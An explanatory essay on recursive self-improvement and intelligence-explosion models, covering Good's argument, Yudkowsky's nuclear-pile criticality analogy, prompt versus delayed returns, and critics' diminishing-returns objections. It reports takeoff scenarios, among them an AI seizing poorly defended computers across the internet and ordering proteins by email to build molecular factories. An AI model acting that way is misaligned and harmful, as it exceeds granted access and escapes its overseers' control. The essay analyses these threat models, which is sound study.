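# Criticality models of AI self-improvement: would a system slightly smarter than its designers quickly compound?

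## The question and the concepts needed to follow it

Recursive self-improvement is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to make better AI, which is then used to make still better AI. Mathematicians, philosophers and economists have argued since the 1960s about where this process would lead. It might lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-feeding rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level, or it might speed up ordinary research somewhat and then fade. The argument was about hypothetical machines for decades, but it now applies to existing ones. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that AI systems already automate significant parts of AI research, although no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

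Suppose a company builds an AI that is 10 per cent better at AI research than its human designers, who score 100 on some agreed measure, and sets it to work on the next model. If each AI can build a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the scores are 110, 121, 133 and so on, and the twenty-fifth AI has more than ten times the human score. But the easiest improvements may be found first, so that later gains are smaller. If the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the scores are 110, 115.5, 118.4 and so on, and never reach 122. Every AI builds a better successor in both cases, and only the size of the gains differs.

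In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a pile of uranium, in which a chain reaction either dies out or grows. Critics reply that research gets harder no matter who does it, so an AI would face the same diminishing returns as its engineers.

### Good's argument

The classic case for an explosion comes from Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. His reasoning takes up one paragraph and runs in four steps:

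1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The argument is fairly solid up to the step where the machine designs a better one. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) answered the objection that a machine could beat people at design and still be unable to surpass itself. People built the first such machine, so it is within the reach of human design. A designer better than any human can go beyond that reach, and can therefore design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor.

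The disputed step is the inference that if a machine can design a better machine, improvements will keep coming, and quickly. In Chalmers's own example, each machine designs a better one, but the gains shrink from 10 to 5 to 2.5 per cent and no explosion follows. An explosion also requires what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument. It could fail because intelligence has a ceiling, because returns diminish, or because more intelligent systems need not be better designers. He adds that the thesis need only hold for one kind of AI and for a limited number of sizeable steps, perhaps a hundred.

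The steps in Good's argument include no claim about time, so the conclusion that machines would improve quickly needs another premise. Chalmers supplies one by assuming that the machines would run on hardware much faster than the human brain. Good also started from a machine far more intelligent than any human, whereas the dispute today is often about one only slightly smarter than its designers.

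Few participants now claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky, who thinks one is plausible, treats it as a quantitative question whether an AI can get sustained returns by reinvesting improvements in thinking into further improvements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds the process back. The argument therefore depends on how large these effects are, and a few concepts from economics help to describe them.

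### Feedback, difficulty, efficiency and elasticity

A feedback loop exists when a system's output later becomes its input. Savings of £100 at 5 per cent interest earn £5 in the first year and £5.25 in the second, and the extra 25p comes from feedback. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain describes people asking an AI to create a better AI, its child, and then asking the child to create a child of its own. Feedback alone is little evidence that AI will improve rapidly. Cunningham and colleagues observe that most technologies arguably have some feedback, and that AI has had it for a long time.

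Diminishing returns have the opposite effect, because each further improvement takes more research effort than the one before. Suppose the first doubling of a program's speed takes 10 researcher-years, the second 20 and the third 40. A fixed team of ten would then need one year, two years and four years. If each doubling also made the team twice as productive, every doubling would take one year despite the growing difficulty. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, according to Cunningham and colleagues, steady progress has required ever more research effort, which suggests that difficulty usually grows faster than the help from past discoveries.

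Diminishing returns do not always produce a plateau, though. If the gain in each round is 10 per cent divided by the round number (10 per cent, then 5, then 3.3, then 2.5), the total still grows without limit, although it takes more than six hundred rounds to double.

In most recent models of AI self-improvement, the quantity that improves is algorithmic efficiency, written *A*. It rises as the compute (computing power) needed to reach a given capability falls. Willison (2026) transcribed an example from a video that the AI company Anthropic made for investors. A developer needs 100 units of compute to train a certain model, then finds a method that needs only 25, so *A* rises fourfold. The developer can train the same model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train a model that would previously have needed 400. Buying more chips also makes better models possible, but it does not change *A*.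 Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means *A* doubled about every nine months.

Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the other inputs stay the same. If 1 per cent more researchers make 0.5 per cent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5. If it stays at 0.5 as the number of researchers grows, doubling the researchers multiplies discoveries by the square root of two, a rise of about 41 per cent.

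Elasticities matter because each link in the loop can be strong or weak. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster. In a 2026 note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, called the link from capability to the pace of discovery the most uncertain.

### Growth by doubling times

Words like "accelerating" and "explosive" can describe quite different curves. The simplest way to tell them apart is by how long each successive doubling takes. The three quantities below all start at 1 and reach 2 after one year.

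| Level reached | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 4 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 8 | 7 years | 3 years | 1.75 years |
| 16 | 15 years | 4 years | 1.875 years |
| Time per doubling | lengthens | stays constant | shrinks |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so each doubling takes the same time. In the right-hand column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the quantity would pass every finite level before the end of the second year.

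Chalmers recounts an argument of this last kind from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, who later marked the essay obsolete. Yudkowsky assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once AIs are the designers, each doubling of their speed halves the calendar time the work takes. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings occur within four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules this out, but he sees no reason to think that human thought is anywhere near the physical limits.

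Doubling times can keep shrinking without the quantity ever reaching infinity in finite time. If the first doubling takes one year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit, so the quantity is finite at every date. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Most other writers, including Good, use the term more loosely.

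Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, put the doubling time for the length of task that AI systems can reliably complete at about four months, down from seven months on the earlier trend. This is faster-than-exponential growth over that period, but it does not establish that AI caused the change. AI companies were also rapidly hiring staff and buying chips, and either could have shortened the doubling time. A stricter standard is self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising while outside inputs such as human staff and chips stay fixed. No company has tested this by holding its own inputs fixed, so researchers have to infer whether it would happen.

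The choice of measure also affects the shape of the growth curve. A quantity that doubles every year grows exponentially, but the *number* of its doublings grows linearly, by one a year. Chalmers concedes that almost any measure of intelligence on which Good's argument succeeds has a rescaled version, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. This is less of a problem for algorithmic efficiency, because it has a natural unit, the compute saved. But *A* doesn't directly measure what most people care about. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets better rapidly at optimising algorithms but much more slowly at the rest of the work in an economy.

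### Competing uses of "recursive self-improvement"

People who accept all of this can still misunderstand one another, because the name of the process has no settled meaning. According to the METR note, everyone uses it to refer to some feedback from what models can do to how models improve. Some writers apply it to any such feedback, others only to runaway feedback, which is strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, and others only to a process that runs without people. The two researchers stopped using it as a technical term and wrote about the strength of the feedback instead.

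Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, defines recursive self-improvement strictly, as a closed loop in which each round brings bigger improvements than the last and no efficiency is lost to friction. He accepts that models have become central to their own development, but expects friction to prevent those conditions from being met and progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the Anthropic piece with that definition, has used the term in both this "maximalist" sense and a "prosaic" one, meaning a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI labs. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected these and about two dozen other definitions going back to Good. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement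 in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found similar inconsistency in the technical literature, where labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" cover very different ambitions.

Autonomy and acceleration are separate properties of AI research. A laboratory with no people in it will slow down if discoveries get harder fast enough, while one where people still choose every research question can speed up if its tools improve fast enough. Two people who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement began years ago or has yet to begin may therefore agree on every fact and differ only in how they define the term. The broad sense, in which AI helps make better AI that then joins in the work, seems more useful because it leaves open how strong the feedback is.

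### Compounding, speed and duration

Three questions about that feedback are worth keeping apart: do improvements compound, how fast, and for how long?

Improvements compound when each round of gains makes possible a next round at least as large in proportion. The steady 10 per cent gains meet this condition, unlike the halving gains. The proportionality thesis is a proposed answer to whether AI self-improvement would meet it.

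Speed also depends on the generation time, which is how long an improvement takes to go once round the loop and return as better research. At a steady 10 per cent a round, capability doubles in a little over seven rounds. If a round takes a year, because each new model needs long experiments and training runs, doubling takes about seven years and institutions have time to react. If a round takes a week, doubling takes less than two months. The feedback is equally strong in both cases, so evidence that improvements compound does not by itself support a forecast of a sudden take-off.

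Duration matters because strong feedback can run out of things to improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up some parts of model-building and not others. If a training process has two stages that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one, then even eliminating that stage's compute use would only double *A* before progress stalls. Some components also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can at most double its efficiency. Shortages of data, compute or experiments could also end an acceleration. The METR note does not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and it does not rule out an acceleration that is both rapid and extended.

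Self-improvement must eventually reach some limit, but we can't infer much from that about how far AI would get first. Twenty-five rounds of 10 per cent improvement give a more than tenfold rise. A process that stalled at the thirtieth round would therefore still have taken AI far past its designers, while one that stalled at the third would be hard to notice.

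## Yudkowsky's chain-reaction model of self-improvement

Yudkowsky developed the comparison with uranium over several years. It appears in his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. He returned to it in late 2008, in blog posts during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which the two later published as a book. His 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, contains the fullest version.

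Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter mainly argues that an AI's abilities could leap upwards once it passes "some threshold of criticality". He reasons that earlier processes of improvement could not redesign themselves. Natural selection produced better organisms while selection itself stayed much the same, and people have built up science with brains that have hardly changed in 10,000 years. An AI could rewrite the code it thinks with, so one improvement could also make it better at finding the next. He compares this to a pen balanced on its tip, which gravity pulls further and faster in whichever direction it starts to lean.

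The pen example explains why improvement might speed up, but not why there should be a threshold. Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to explain that.

### The Chicago pile

In 1942, physicists under Enrico Fermi built a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. A uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits. Some escape the pile, and others split more uranium atoms, which releases more neutrons. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. A larger pile has a higher *k* because a neutron passes more uranium on its way out.

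Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. His crew finished the 57th on the night of 1 December, with cadmium-covered rods in place to keep the reaction down. Cadmium absorbs neutrons, so pulling a rod out raises *k*. The next day the team withdrew the last rod in stages. Each time, the neutron count rose for a while and then levelled off, as Fermi had said it would. At 3.25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the trace on the recorder would not level off. The count doubled every two minutes, rising about 16,000-fold in the twenty-eight minutes before he shut the pile down.

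With *k* below 1, the reaction levelled off instead of dying out because some uranium atoms split spontaneously, giving the pile a small, constant supply of fresh neutrons. Suppose 100 fresh neutrons appear in each generation and *k* is 0.9. Each batch of 100 leads to 90, then 81, then about 73, and the total present settles at 100 divided by (1 − 0.9), or 1,000. At *k* = 0.99 it settles at 10,000, and at 0.999 at 100,000. Each rod position therefore had its own plateau, and the plateaus rose steeply as *k* approached 1. At 1 and above, individual neutrons behave as before, but the total has no limit.

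Reactor engineers call a pile critical when *k* is exactly 1 and supercritical when *k* is above 1. Yudkowsky uses the words more loosely, calling a pile "critical" when *k* is slightly above 1 and "supercritical" when *k* is far above 1. Fermi's pile ran at *k* = 1.0006, which an engineer would call slightly supercritical.

### Why the pile took two minutes to double

At *k* = 1.0006 the neutron count grows by 0.06 per cent per generation, so it doubles in about 1,155 generations (ln 2 / ln 1.0006). Most neutrons appear within about 0.0001 seconds of a fission. At that pace doubling would take roughly a tenth of a second, but the real pile took a thousand times longer.

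The difference comes from the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that physicists call delayed. Fission releases the rest, called prompt neutrons, almost immediately. Delayed neutrons come from the decay of fission products, on average about ten seconds after the fission. That lag is so long that they dominate the average generation time even though they are rare.

In the Bostrom and Cirkovic volume, Yudkowsky puts that average at about 0.1 seconds, which does give a doubling time of about two minutes. But for every 100 fissions he counts 242 neutrons at 0.0001 seconds and 1.58 at ten seconds, which average 0.065 seconds and imply a doubling time of about 75 seconds. The difference is small compared with the factor of a thousand that he wants to explain.

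Delayed neutrons also kept the reaction going. Counting only prompt neutrons, the pile's *k* was 1.0006 × 0.994, or 0.9946. A chain of prompt neutrons alone would have halved about every 128 generations and died out within a fraction of a second. The pile could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived, which gave Fermi time to watch it and shut it down. The table shows how close the pile was to growing on prompt neutrons alone, which would have been much faster.

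| *k*, all neutrons | *k*, prompt neutrons only | Neutron count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9994 | 0.9934 | levels off at about 1,700 times the fresh supply per generation |
| 1.0006 | 0.9946 | doubles every two minutes |
| 1.0066 | 1.0006 | doubles about every tenth of a second |

From the first row to the second, *k* rises by about 0.1 per cent and the plateau disappears. From the second to the third, it rises by 0.6 per cent and growth becomes about a thousand times faster, because prompt neutrons can now sustain the reaction without the delayed ones.

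### Improvements in place of neutrons

In the AI analogy, improvements take the place of neutrons, and *k* is the average number of further improvements that each one triggers. Yudkowsky drew two lessons from the pile in the 2008 chapter. The first is that the speed of AI research is a poor guide to the speed of the finished AI, since the pile took years to build and then behaved on the timescale of neutrons. The second is that a slow, steady cause can have an abrupt effect, as the reaction became self-sustaining without anyone at Chicago suddenly adding a lot more uranium. In his post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a Fermi who reasoned that 57 layers ought not to behave very differently from 56, and suggests that this mistake would have endangered students at the university.

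The arithmetic of the pile has two further consequences for AI, which Yudkowsky emphasizes less. First, a *k* below 1 can still be very useful. Suppose human researchers make 100 improvements and each improvement, whoever makes it, triggers 0.9 more on average. The total is 1,000, ten times what it would have been without feedback. If the people stopped, progress would soon fade. A laboratory could therefore benefit enormously from AI while remaining below the threshold, so a large speed-up does not by itself show that the process would sustain itself.

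Second, a constant *k* above 1 produces ordinary exponential growth. The pile's reaction rate kept doubling every two minutes. Savings at 5 per cent a year have a *k* of 1.05, far higher than the pile's, but take fourteen years to double because each generation lasts a year. Growth is faster than exponential only if *k* keeps rising or the generations keep getting shorter. In Yudkowsky's account, growth after the threshold therefore depends on how the AI changes its own *k* and generation time.

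### The three cases

Yudkowsky set out three positions in the 2013 report, each with an argument and a scenario.

He calls the first, with *k* below one, the "intelligence fizzle". The argument is that for most interesting problems in computer science, a steady gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, because the space of possible solutions is vast and the easy ones are found first. An AI that puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself then gets back only about log *w*, and reinvesting that return adds almost nothing. With a million units of work and logarithms to base 10, the return is 6 units, and adding those 6 to the original million raises the return to 6.000003. In the accompanying scenario, engineers can build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million such AIs accomplish little more than one, so few are worth the cost. Faster chips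 stop paying for themselves, and life goes on much as before for centuries.

AI systems now do a good deal of skilled work, including work on AI itself, so the idea that they would not be worth building was wrong. But the metaphorical *k* could still be below one, because a system can be worth its cost without sustaining its own improvement.

In the second case, the "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above one. The world economy consists of intelligent people who constantly reinvest their discoveries, yet it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, without collapsing or exploding. Proponents see no reason why a switch from brains to chips should change that. They add that any single AI would be small beside an economy of seven billion people, so most progress would come from outside it. AIs would take over cognitive work gradually, and the growth rate would rise to a new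 level. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though without Hanson's confirmation. Growth could still be very fast, since Hanson predicts that the world economy would double in somewhere between a month and a year, but Yudkowsky allows that people would have some chance to react.

The third case, the "intelligence explosion", has a prompt *k* well above one. (A nuclear weapon's *k* might be about 2.3, which already counts as vastly above one.) Yudkowsky argues partly from human evolution, in which large gains in ability did not take exponentially more selection. He also points out that farming, science and computers all compounded even though people could not use the gains to build themselves bigger or faster brains. An AI could, so he expects its growth curve to rise sharply above the human one. In his scenario, the first AI with sustainable returns rewrites its software or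 acquires far more hardware. By the time those gains run out, it is clever enough to design proteins, which it orders by email from laboratories. It uses them to build molecular factories and then much faster processors.

Yudkowsky warns that these three cases are points on a spectrum that combines several independent factors into one number. The step from combustion to explosion, for instance, changes both the strength of the feedback and its delay. A process with a *k* of 2 that needed five years per round to build a chip factory would double every five years. One with a *k* of 1.01 and hour-long rounds would double in about three days. The three cases include neither combination.

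### Prompt and delayed returns for an AI

Yudkowsky changed how he used "prompt" between 2008 and 2013. In the 2008 chapter, an AI goes "prompt critical" when it decides to improve itself at full speed, and he notes that an AI able to grow quickly might choose a slower, more manageable course. In the 2013 report, the word describes the returns, and an AI is prompt critical if it can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories. Better code and access to existing computers are prompt gains, while a new generation of chips is a delayed one.

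The distinction matters because a single *k* doesn't show whether prompt gains can sustain the process without the delayed ones. If each software improvement triggers 0.9 others on average and better chips bring the total to 1.1, the process compounds, but only as fast as factories can supply those chips. If software alone gives 1.1, the process can compound without waiting for new chips.

An AI might also begin below the prompt threshold and then cross it. In *Hard Takeoff*, a post of December 2008, Yudkowsky imagines an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to carry out the improvements it already has in mind. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents much more computing power legally. He supposes that 10,000 times the computing power might make it only ten times faster at improving itself. That would still cut the fifty years to five,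 and every later improvement would run on the added hardware and be more likely to lead to others. He compares this to adding uranium, which raises *k* without changing how any neutron behaves. But the hardware gain happens only once, so it produces lasting growth only if it lifts the AI over the threshold.

Chip-making has both sorts of return, and Yudkowsky once misjudged the balance between them. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he proposed testing the strength of a feedback loop by giving the chip-maker Intel much older or much newer computers and seeing how far its progress slowed or sped up. He guessed that the effect would be small. A reader who had worked at Intel replied that more computing power sped up progress almost in proportion. He estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, design cycles would run hundreds of times faster. But making transistors smaller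 also took a lot of physical experimentation, much of which would go no faster. Yudkowsky replied that he had had no idea how heavily Intel relied on simulating the physics of its chips.

The exchange partly supports Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, because feedback through computing can be stronger than an outsider supposes. But the scenario also requires the AI to get through the physical stage quickly, and at Intel, more computing sped up that stage the least.

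### A flat line or a sharp rise

The most ambitious claim in Yudkowsky's 2008 posts is that a self-improving AI is unlikely to improve at a moderate pace. He starts with the example of a bond. If an investor spends the interest each year, the total received is *y* = *mt*, where *t* is time and *m* is the yearly payment. Reinvesting the interest feeds the output back in, so the equation becomes d*y*/d*t* = *my* and growth is exponential instead of linear.

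He then applies the same step to the history of intelligence. Natural selection, working at a roughly constant strength, improved brains at a steady or slightly accelerating rate. Human brains, themselves roughly constant, produced technology at a roughly exponential rate. In a self-improving AI, the technology would be the brain, so each improvement would feed back into the system that produced it. According to *Hard Takeoff*, this process should either peter out or "go FOOM", his term for an explosive rise within weeks or hours. Anything in between would need "an exactly right law of diminishing returns" to pass through what he calls the "soft takeoff keyhole".

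He does not think that feedback always leads to runaway improvement. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, may be able to optimise itself, but this speeds it up only once. EURISKO, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stopped making progress. He wrote in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion* that most AIs would not take off.

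A small family of equations can test whether the keyhole is so narrow. Let the rate of improvement be proportional to *y* raised to some power *p*, where *y* is the AI's current level. If *p* is 1, growth is exponential. If *p* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, because further improvement gets harder faster than earlier gains help. If *p* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. In the table, the first doubling takes one year.

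| *p* | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 years | 1,023 years |
| 0.5 | 23 years | 75 years |
| 0.9 | 1.9 years | 14 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| 1.5 | 16 days | 3.3 years |

Yudkowsky is right that growth at a constant exponential rate forever requires *p* to be exactly 1, and that this would be a strange coincidence. Over a hundred doublings, even small departures from 1 matter a great deal. The hundredth doubling takes over 900 years at *p* = 0.9 and about nine hours at *p* = 1.1.

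But growth can stay moderate over a limited range without *p* having a precise value. For any *p* between 0.9 and 1.1, the AI improves a thousandfold in roughly seven to fourteen years, and a person living through it would see something close to steady exponential growth. Growth also continues when *p* is below 1. At *p* = 0.5, the AI keeps improving without limit, although each doubling takes longer than the last. So *p* must fall in a narrow range for growth to stay moderate over the very long run, but the range is fairly wide for a rise that would already take AI far beyond its designers. Later models of AI research replace *p* with quantities that economists can try to measure.

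One reader of *Hard Takeoff* raised a different objection, that *m* can take any value in the bond equation, so no special value separates slow from fast. Yudkowsky's other argument, from the same comments, is relevant here. He wrote that human timescales are a narrow band within all possible timescales, much as temperatures that people can live in are rare in a universe of stars and near-vacuum. An AI's pace, he argued, would probably fall outside that band, either so slow that it seems stuck or too fast to follow.

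That would be persuasive if an AI's pace were independent of ours. Another commenter pointed out that at first it depends largely on ours, because people do the early work of improving the AI and for some time afterwards still make the parts it needs. A process that starts within the human band has to leave it, and how quickly it leaves depends on the strength of the feedback, which is what is in dispute.

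*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 argument as the canonical statement of the discontinuous view. It distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is merely fast. Progress is discontinuous if AI switches to a new mode of growth, with a sudden step in its ability or in its rate of improvement. Progress along a single smooth curve can also be fast. When *p* is above 1, the equation gives a smooth curve of this kind, so feedback alone supports a fast rise more directly than a discontinuous one. Yudkowsky's case for a discontinuity relies on other events, such as a sudden gain in hardware or the moment when an AI first becomes able to do AI theory.

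Yudkowsky declined to calculate how self-improvement would unfold, because real progress would include bottlenecks, lucky finds and insights that feedback would amplify. A commenter asked whether he should then say he did not know what would happen. He answered that predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is a different problem from estimating how small a gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. The distinction is fair, but the size of the gap also depends on assumptions about returns, which he said he could not quantify.

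### Where the comparison breaks down

In a footnote to the 2013 report, Yudkowsky writes that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that "no argument by analogy is intended". He uses the pile as a simple process to study before a more complicated one. It shows that a smooth increase in feedback can have an abrupt effect, but determining whether AI research has such a threshold requires separate evidence.

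He names one difference between a pile and an AI that would favour an explosion. The bricks in a pile do not push out a cadmium rod or rearrange themselves around it, but a capable AI that ran short of some resource might look for a substitute, as firms do. He therefore thinks the subject has more in common with economics than with physics.

The other difference, which he discusses in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, makes the outcome less predictable. Every fission is like the last, but nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code repeatedly, so each step needs a new idea. AI's *k* is therefore an average over discoveries that have little in common, and it may change as the AI improves. If the easy discoveries come first, *k* could start above 1 and fall below it, in which case growth would compound at first and then end even without an outside limit.

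Nobody knows the value of *k* for AI. Fermi could predict the layer at which the pile would go critical because he understood neutrons and uranium. Yudkowsky says that nobody understands comparably well how hard it is to improve a thinking machine, and that we can hope to answer only coarser questions, such as whether the process could become self-sustaining at all. A reader of the 2008 post used the Fermi story to argue against him, observing that Fermi had a tested model and a precise prediction, and that in the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, Hanson was the one claiming an established body of theory. Another reader replied that Hanson had only fitted a line loosely to a few historical events. Both points are fair, since neither man had anything close to Fermi's knowledge of his subject.

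### What he has kept and what he has changed

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that the AI researcher Paul Christiano took over from Hanson as the leading defender of gradual progress. Yudkowsky kept using the nuclear pile analogy against the gradualists. They claim, among other things, that merely very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. Yudkowsky agreed that this was probably true but said it wasn't much comfort, because the almost critical pile existed only an hour before the critical one.

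In 2025 he and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its website retells the Chicago story in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*. The emphasis has moved from the speed of the reaction to Fermi's understanding of it. In this version, the pile has few of the precautions that a modern inspector would demand, and it is safe because Fermi knew in advance what it would do and how little further he could go. Even good physics left room for surprises, as when the Castle Bravo bomb test had three times its expected yield because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium was inert. The website concludes that people are very far from modelling AI even a fraction as well as Fermi modelled his pile.

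If Anyone Builds It keeps the idea of a threshold but puts less weight on self-improvement as its cause. Its page on whether AI will cross critical thresholds and take off gives the answer "Probably" and lists feedback between AIs that build better AIs as one possible mechanism among several. Others include better long-term memory or some last missing ability that makes the rest far more useful, as may have happened when human ancestors pulled ahead of other apes. Nobody knows where these thresholds lie, and a smooth trend in measured ability does not show that they are distant.

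The largest change is that the argument depends less on the model. In 2008, fast, self-reinforcing improvement was central to Yudkowsky's picture of AI. The 2025 website calls it "decently likely" that an AI will improve itself to superintelligence with unprecedented speed, but says the book's argument doesn't need this. It requires only that AIs keep improving, quickly or slowly, until they surpass people. Thresholds matter to that argument mainly because they could shorten the time left to respond.

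## The objection that diminishing returns bind AI and engineers alike

Yudkowsky's critics argue that the difficulty of research lies in the problem itself, so it is the same for a person or a program. Suppose engineers have used up the simple ways of making AI training more efficient, and the next three doublings of algorithmic efficiency (*A*) would take them 200, 400 and 800 researcher-years. They build an AI that is 10 per cent more productive than they are and hand over the work. After each doubling, the AI builds a successor that is another 10 per cent more productive. The three doublings now take 182, 331 and 601 years of labour. The work becomes twice as hard each round while the workers improve by only 10 per cent, so with the same number of workers, each doubling still takes much longer than the last. The objection therefore holds even if intelligence has no ceiling, as long as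 difficulty rises faster than the workers improve.

### Versions of the objection

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves wrote in 2011 that a "complexity brake" slows the science of intelligence, because each advance leaves researchers with something more complicated to understand. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their remark that understanding the brain's neural structure was "getting harder as we learn more". According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen wanted to show that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045, contrary to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction. AI Impacts found the case hard to assess because it was purely qualitative. We cannot tell whether human-level AI will arrive by a given year just from knowing that progress is slow and has far to go. Without a detailed theory of the brain, engineers have since built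 AI that does a good deal of skilled work, so slow progress in neuroscience has held AI back less than Allen expected.

A brake on AI research itself would matter more, and Lambert describes one in *Lossy self-improvement*, where he revives Allen's idea. His example is post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful one. Over 90 per cent of the challenge, he says, is getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. AI agents are already good at improving a single score, but the best human researchers make many ideas work together, which Lambert expects to keep getting harder as models become more complex.

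Steve Newman, a software engineer, begins *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023) with an AI that is only slightly better than people at designing AI. He compares it to a firm that reinvests its profits in research. The firm spends $10 million a year making widgets, and it spends $5 million developing a process that is 3 per cent more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than sixteen years to pay for itself. Newman rightly concludes that such a firm could not fund an accelerating loop, but his figures fit slow compounding better than none. The saving is a 6 per cent annual return, so if later research paid equally well, reinvested savings would double about every twelve years. The loop fades only if later research pays less. Newman expects it to, because engineers make the easiest improvements first and each change to a finely tuned system has less effect.

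Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, doubts that AI designing AI would be much of a change. People have long used their latest tools to build the next ones, and computers already do calculations for chip designers that no human could. Human programmers are only one part of this system, so if a million times as many agents suddenly started writing better software, he argues, hardware and energy production would soon hold them back. The question would then be whether the whole economy could grow explosively. This objection is partly separate from diminishing returns, since it would apply even if new ideas stayed easy to find.

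Two critics have put the objection into numbers. Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. People first build an AI twice as intelligent as their whole team. It can solve a design problem twice as hard as theirs, but because of the square law its successor is only about 41 per cent more intelligent than itself. The next gain is 19 per cent, then 9, and the series tops out at twice the level of the first AI. (An earlier version, which the writer Gwern quotes, had the AI design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself, although a less intelligent team had just managed to design the AI.)

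Naam's plateau also depends on each AI having the same amount of time and starting its design from scratch. Suppose instead that each AI builds on the work of those before it, and that the *total* work needed rises with the square of intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent then works twice as fast, but each extra unit of intelligence also takes twice as much work. The two effects cancel, so intelligence keeps rising at a constant rate rather than levelling off or exploding.

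Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, reached a similar result in a 2018 post for CITP, the university's technology policy centre. He observed that chess ratings had risen in roughly a straight line while computing power grew exponentially, and asked whether designing machines might follow the same pattern. If so, intelligence would improve at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After a time *T*, it would have grown roughly as *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than a straight line.

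This feedback is weak. If intelligence starts at 100 and takes one year to double, its logarithm rises by only 15 per cent, so the second doubling takes about twenty-one months. Ten doublings take about 490 years, compared with 1,023 without feedback. Felten admits that nobody knows whether machine design is like this, though he finds it very plausible because of his background in complexity theory. He concludes that people who predict an explosion have the burden of proof. His example shows that returns could be logarithmic, which is enough to refute Good's "unquestionably", but it does not show that they are.

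### The Jones equation with human and AI labour

Rising difficulty is only half of what determines the pace of research. The other half is how much research effort goes in, and an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 keeps the two apart. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how it applies to AI. Leaving out a constant, it is:

d*A*/d*t* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

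The left side is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves, and *L* is the number of researchers. Lambda (λ) is the elasticity of discovery with respect to research effort, and is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. At λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make about 52 per cent more progress. Beta (β) measures how quickly further improvement gets harder.

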